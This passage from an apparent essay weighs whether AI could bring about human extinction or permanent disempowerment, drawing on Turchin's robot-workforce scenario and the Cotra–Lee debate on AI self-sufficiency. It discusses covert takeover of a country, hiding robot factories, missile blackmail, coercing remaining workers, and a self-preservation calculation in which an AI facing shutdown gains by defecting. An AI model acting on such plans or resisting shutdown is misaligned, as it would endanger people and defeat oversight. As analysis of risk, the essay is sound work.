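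In a discussion below the Observatory's article, one reader objected that losing control to an AI would not make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The reply was that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out whatever plan it chose. This assumes that the AI would last that long, which no computer can do without replacement parts. People or machines would have to make those parts, so an AI that ruled for centuries would need some form of reproduction, even if human workers carried it out.

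Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, though they may remain alive and even prosperous. They argue that evidence for one step towards extinction does not support the next, and that anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The Dutch example is evidence about how people lose control, but it provides little evidence about how they would all die.

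Permanent disempowerment would itself be an existential catastrophe, and a machine that used its missiles for blackmail could in principle cause it. But permanence would be hard to achieve. If people had only a 2% chance each year of secretly disabling the machine, the machine would have a 13% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. The technicians who serviced its missiles would have the best opportunities to disable it. A more capable AI could reduce that 2% by watching the technicians closely, but only if it controlled much more than missiles.

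### Turchin's argument that robots must come first

Alexey Turchin, who also doubted that drone swarms alone could threaten human survival, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI would have to build a robot workforce before it could kill everyone and take over the planet. Older scenarios relied on nanotechnology in which microscopic robots copy themselves. Many people find these scenarios implausible, so Turchin describes one with more ordinary machines. In it, an AI secretly takes power in one country and rules through human politicians. It has robots build more robots until they can run an economy, and only then attacks the rest of the world.

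Nuclear missiles come late in this plan. Turchin thinks armed forces are unlikely to put an AI in charge of their nuclear weapons because they are cautious and fear hacking, but an AI that already ruled a country would get the country's arsenal anyway. It would also have good reason to delay a launch, because a nuclear war would probably destroy chip factories, power stations and ports that it needed for its robots, which could ruin its chance of replacing people.

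The timetable is the least convincing part. Turchin suggests that building the robots might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that the robot economy would have to become comparable in size to the world economy. If it began at a thousandth of that size, it would have to double about every five weeks to reach it within a year. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. The AI would also have to hide this growth, probably underground and without solar power, because other countries would attack the robots if they found them. Turchin admits that hiding them could be difficult.

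He also allows two exceptions. Without robots, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or it could rule over people instead of killing them. An AI therefore needs robots only if it wants to outlive humanity. A machine that controlled missiles and did not care about outliving humanity would not need robots, but it would still need a weapon that could reach everyone, and missiles almost certainly cannot.

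### How soon could AI do without people?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a "self-sufficient AI population" as AI systems that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips they run on, the power stations, and the robots that maintain everything, so the systems would have to reproduce their hardware as well as copy their software. Cotra argues that AI that killed everyone before reaching this stage would not survive either. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years.

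The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects AI to need people for far longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gives a less than 10% chance that AI will stop needing people within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks the main limit on today's humanoid robots is their software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious problem, because a human body can work for decades and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not worth having. He expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, in scattered places such as mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces.

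They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee suggests that if every worker in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more intelligent systems could recover some of it by trial and error.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If the true number is 30 million, it would have to halve about every eight months to fall to 1,000 in ten years. The last thousand might be the hardest to replace. But an AI that needed only 1,000 workers could perhaps pay or coerce them, so it might become dangerous well before it was fully self-sufficient. Lee doubts that so few people could sustain an AI. Nobody has counted how many are needed now, and Cotra wants someone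 to count them and track how the number changes.

People might also give an AI this independence deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) proposes a "von Neumann's Ark", an AI that would preserve human knowledge after an extinction. It would need robotic arms, the ability to repair and replicate itself, and its own energy supply, which in a nuclear winter might have to come from wind or water. Its purpose would be benign, but a machine built to survive without people would have no practical reason to keep them alive.

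### Would dependence on people restrain an AI?

For now, any AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that people run the power stations, and that the processors AI uses last only about five to seven years. An AI could try to learn to run the power stations and make new processors itself, but it would have to practise to be sure it could. People would more easily notice an AI running its own chip factories than lying about its goals.

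Depending on people gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to spare them, but the strength of that reason varies with its alternatives. Suppose it had a 5% chance of surviving alone and a 50% chance that people would leave it running. If it cared only about lasting long enough to reach its goals, it would do better to cooperate. But if it expected people to switch it off tomorrow, a 5% chance would be better than none. Dependence is therefore least likely to restrain a dangerous AI when people have discovered it and are about to shut it down.

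This restraint also offers little protection against disasters that kill billions of people without causing extinction. Thirty million people are less than 0.4% of the world's population. They would need many others to feed and supply them to keep chip factories running, but an AI might still calculate that it could keep the workers it needed even if most of humanity died.

This reasoning does not apply to a malfunction. A launch program that misreads a sensor could start a war that cuts off its own power supply, because it does not take its own survival into account. AI Impacts accepts that its argument also fails for an AI without long-term goals, and for one willing to destroy itself along with its victims. It adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI that might seek power, but a machine already connected to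 missiles can launch them without any such reason.

An automatic retaliation system that held back to preserve its own electricity supply would be useless as a deterrent, so its builders would have to remove that restraint on purpose.
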